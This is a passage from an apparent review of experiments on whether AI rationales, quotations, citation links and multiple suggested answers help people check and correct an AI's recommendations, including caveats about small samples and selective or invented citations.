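| Probability for each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's rationale | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's rationales scored significantly higher than every other group and well above the AI's 60%. About two thirds of their 24-point advantage over students who saw only the recommendation came from accepting more correct advice, and the rest came from correcting more of the AI's errors. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

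The expert rationales were the short ones from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The AI's rationales had different content, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four possible answers and explain how it related to the argument. These comments can help a student solve the question even when the AI's recommendation is wrong. Suppose an argument concludes from a rise in sales that an advertising campaign worked, and the question is which fact would weaken the argument. The AI might recommend the wrong option but comment that another one, the closure of a competitor's shop, "offers a different cause for the rise". A student who reads this may realise that the closure is the better answer.

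This result conflicts with Fok and Weld, who classified LSAT rationales as unverifiable. They were classifying Bansal and colleagues' short rationales, which gave only a modest advantage here too. But the AI's rationales seem to have given students more to check on the same kind of question, so whether a rationale helps people check an answer may depend on what it contains as much as on the task.

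The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 students, and each student saw only four AI errors. The study had no unaided group, so it cannot establish complementary performance, although it seems unlikely that students would have scored above 72.5% alone when those who saw the AI's answer averaged 48.5%. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. The students needed adequate English, but the researchers did not test it, so some of the benefit may have come from restating difficult text in simpler words.

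### What attributions lack

The successful displays gave information about the problem. A path indicates that a route is open, a quotation shows what a source says, and a comment on an answer choice explains how it bears on an argument. A person can check the maze, the source or the question to see whether the information is true and whether it supports the recommendation. An attribution describes only the model, so it can be accurate even when the recommendation is wrong.

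The heatmaps for the visual puzzles had the same limitation, since students could not test a coloured patch against the pattern. The written rationales stated a rule, but students had to translate it into shapes and positions, much like participants who had to trace written directions through a maze. The researchers suggest this is one reason rationales worked better for verbal questions. But the tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the rationales, so the experiments cannot establish the reason for the difference.

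Showing people a quotation instead of a verdict also leaves them to draw their own conclusion, so they aren't handed a wrong answer when the AI is mistaken. In the fact-checking experiment, this kept some of the benefit of the assistant's work without passing on its mistaken judgment, but it helped people less than a verdict did when the assistant was right. Withholding the verdict therefore makes most sense when the AI is often wrong, as it was on the 280 sentences.

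### Where evidence fails

A genuine quotation can support a false conclusion if it leaves out something important. One claim in Warren and colleagues' study, that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, came from a meme that misrepresented a longer passage. The original passage said this only of badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. An assistant that quoted only the first part would have misled readers with a genuine quotation. Jain and colleagues' assistant had a safeguard against invented quotations but not against selective ones. It did warn participants that the evidence might be insufficient or irrelevant. Showing more of the surrounding text would help, but checking it would take more effort.

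Readers also have to judge whether a source deserves their trust. Warren and colleagues removed the names of sources to avoid bias and told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know where it came from. Some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and some treated statistics as a sign of credibility, although a bad source can also contain precise figures.

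All the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their statements. Kim and colleagues expect that such links would not help and might do harm by making an answer look better supported. This is plausible because, in their experiment, links raised people's average confidence in wrong answers without an explanation from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most people did not open them.

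Showing people more than one answer may help protect them from a persuasive mistake. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deceptive behaviour. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people who saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, scored 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for unaided people and 37.7% for the AI. The gain over unaided people was 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right and a statistically non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

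Evidence also doesn't help people who don't look at it, and readers who already believe an AI's answer may skip a quotation placed next to it. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the AI more were somewhat less likely to report using the evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and more likely to report using the AI's explanations.
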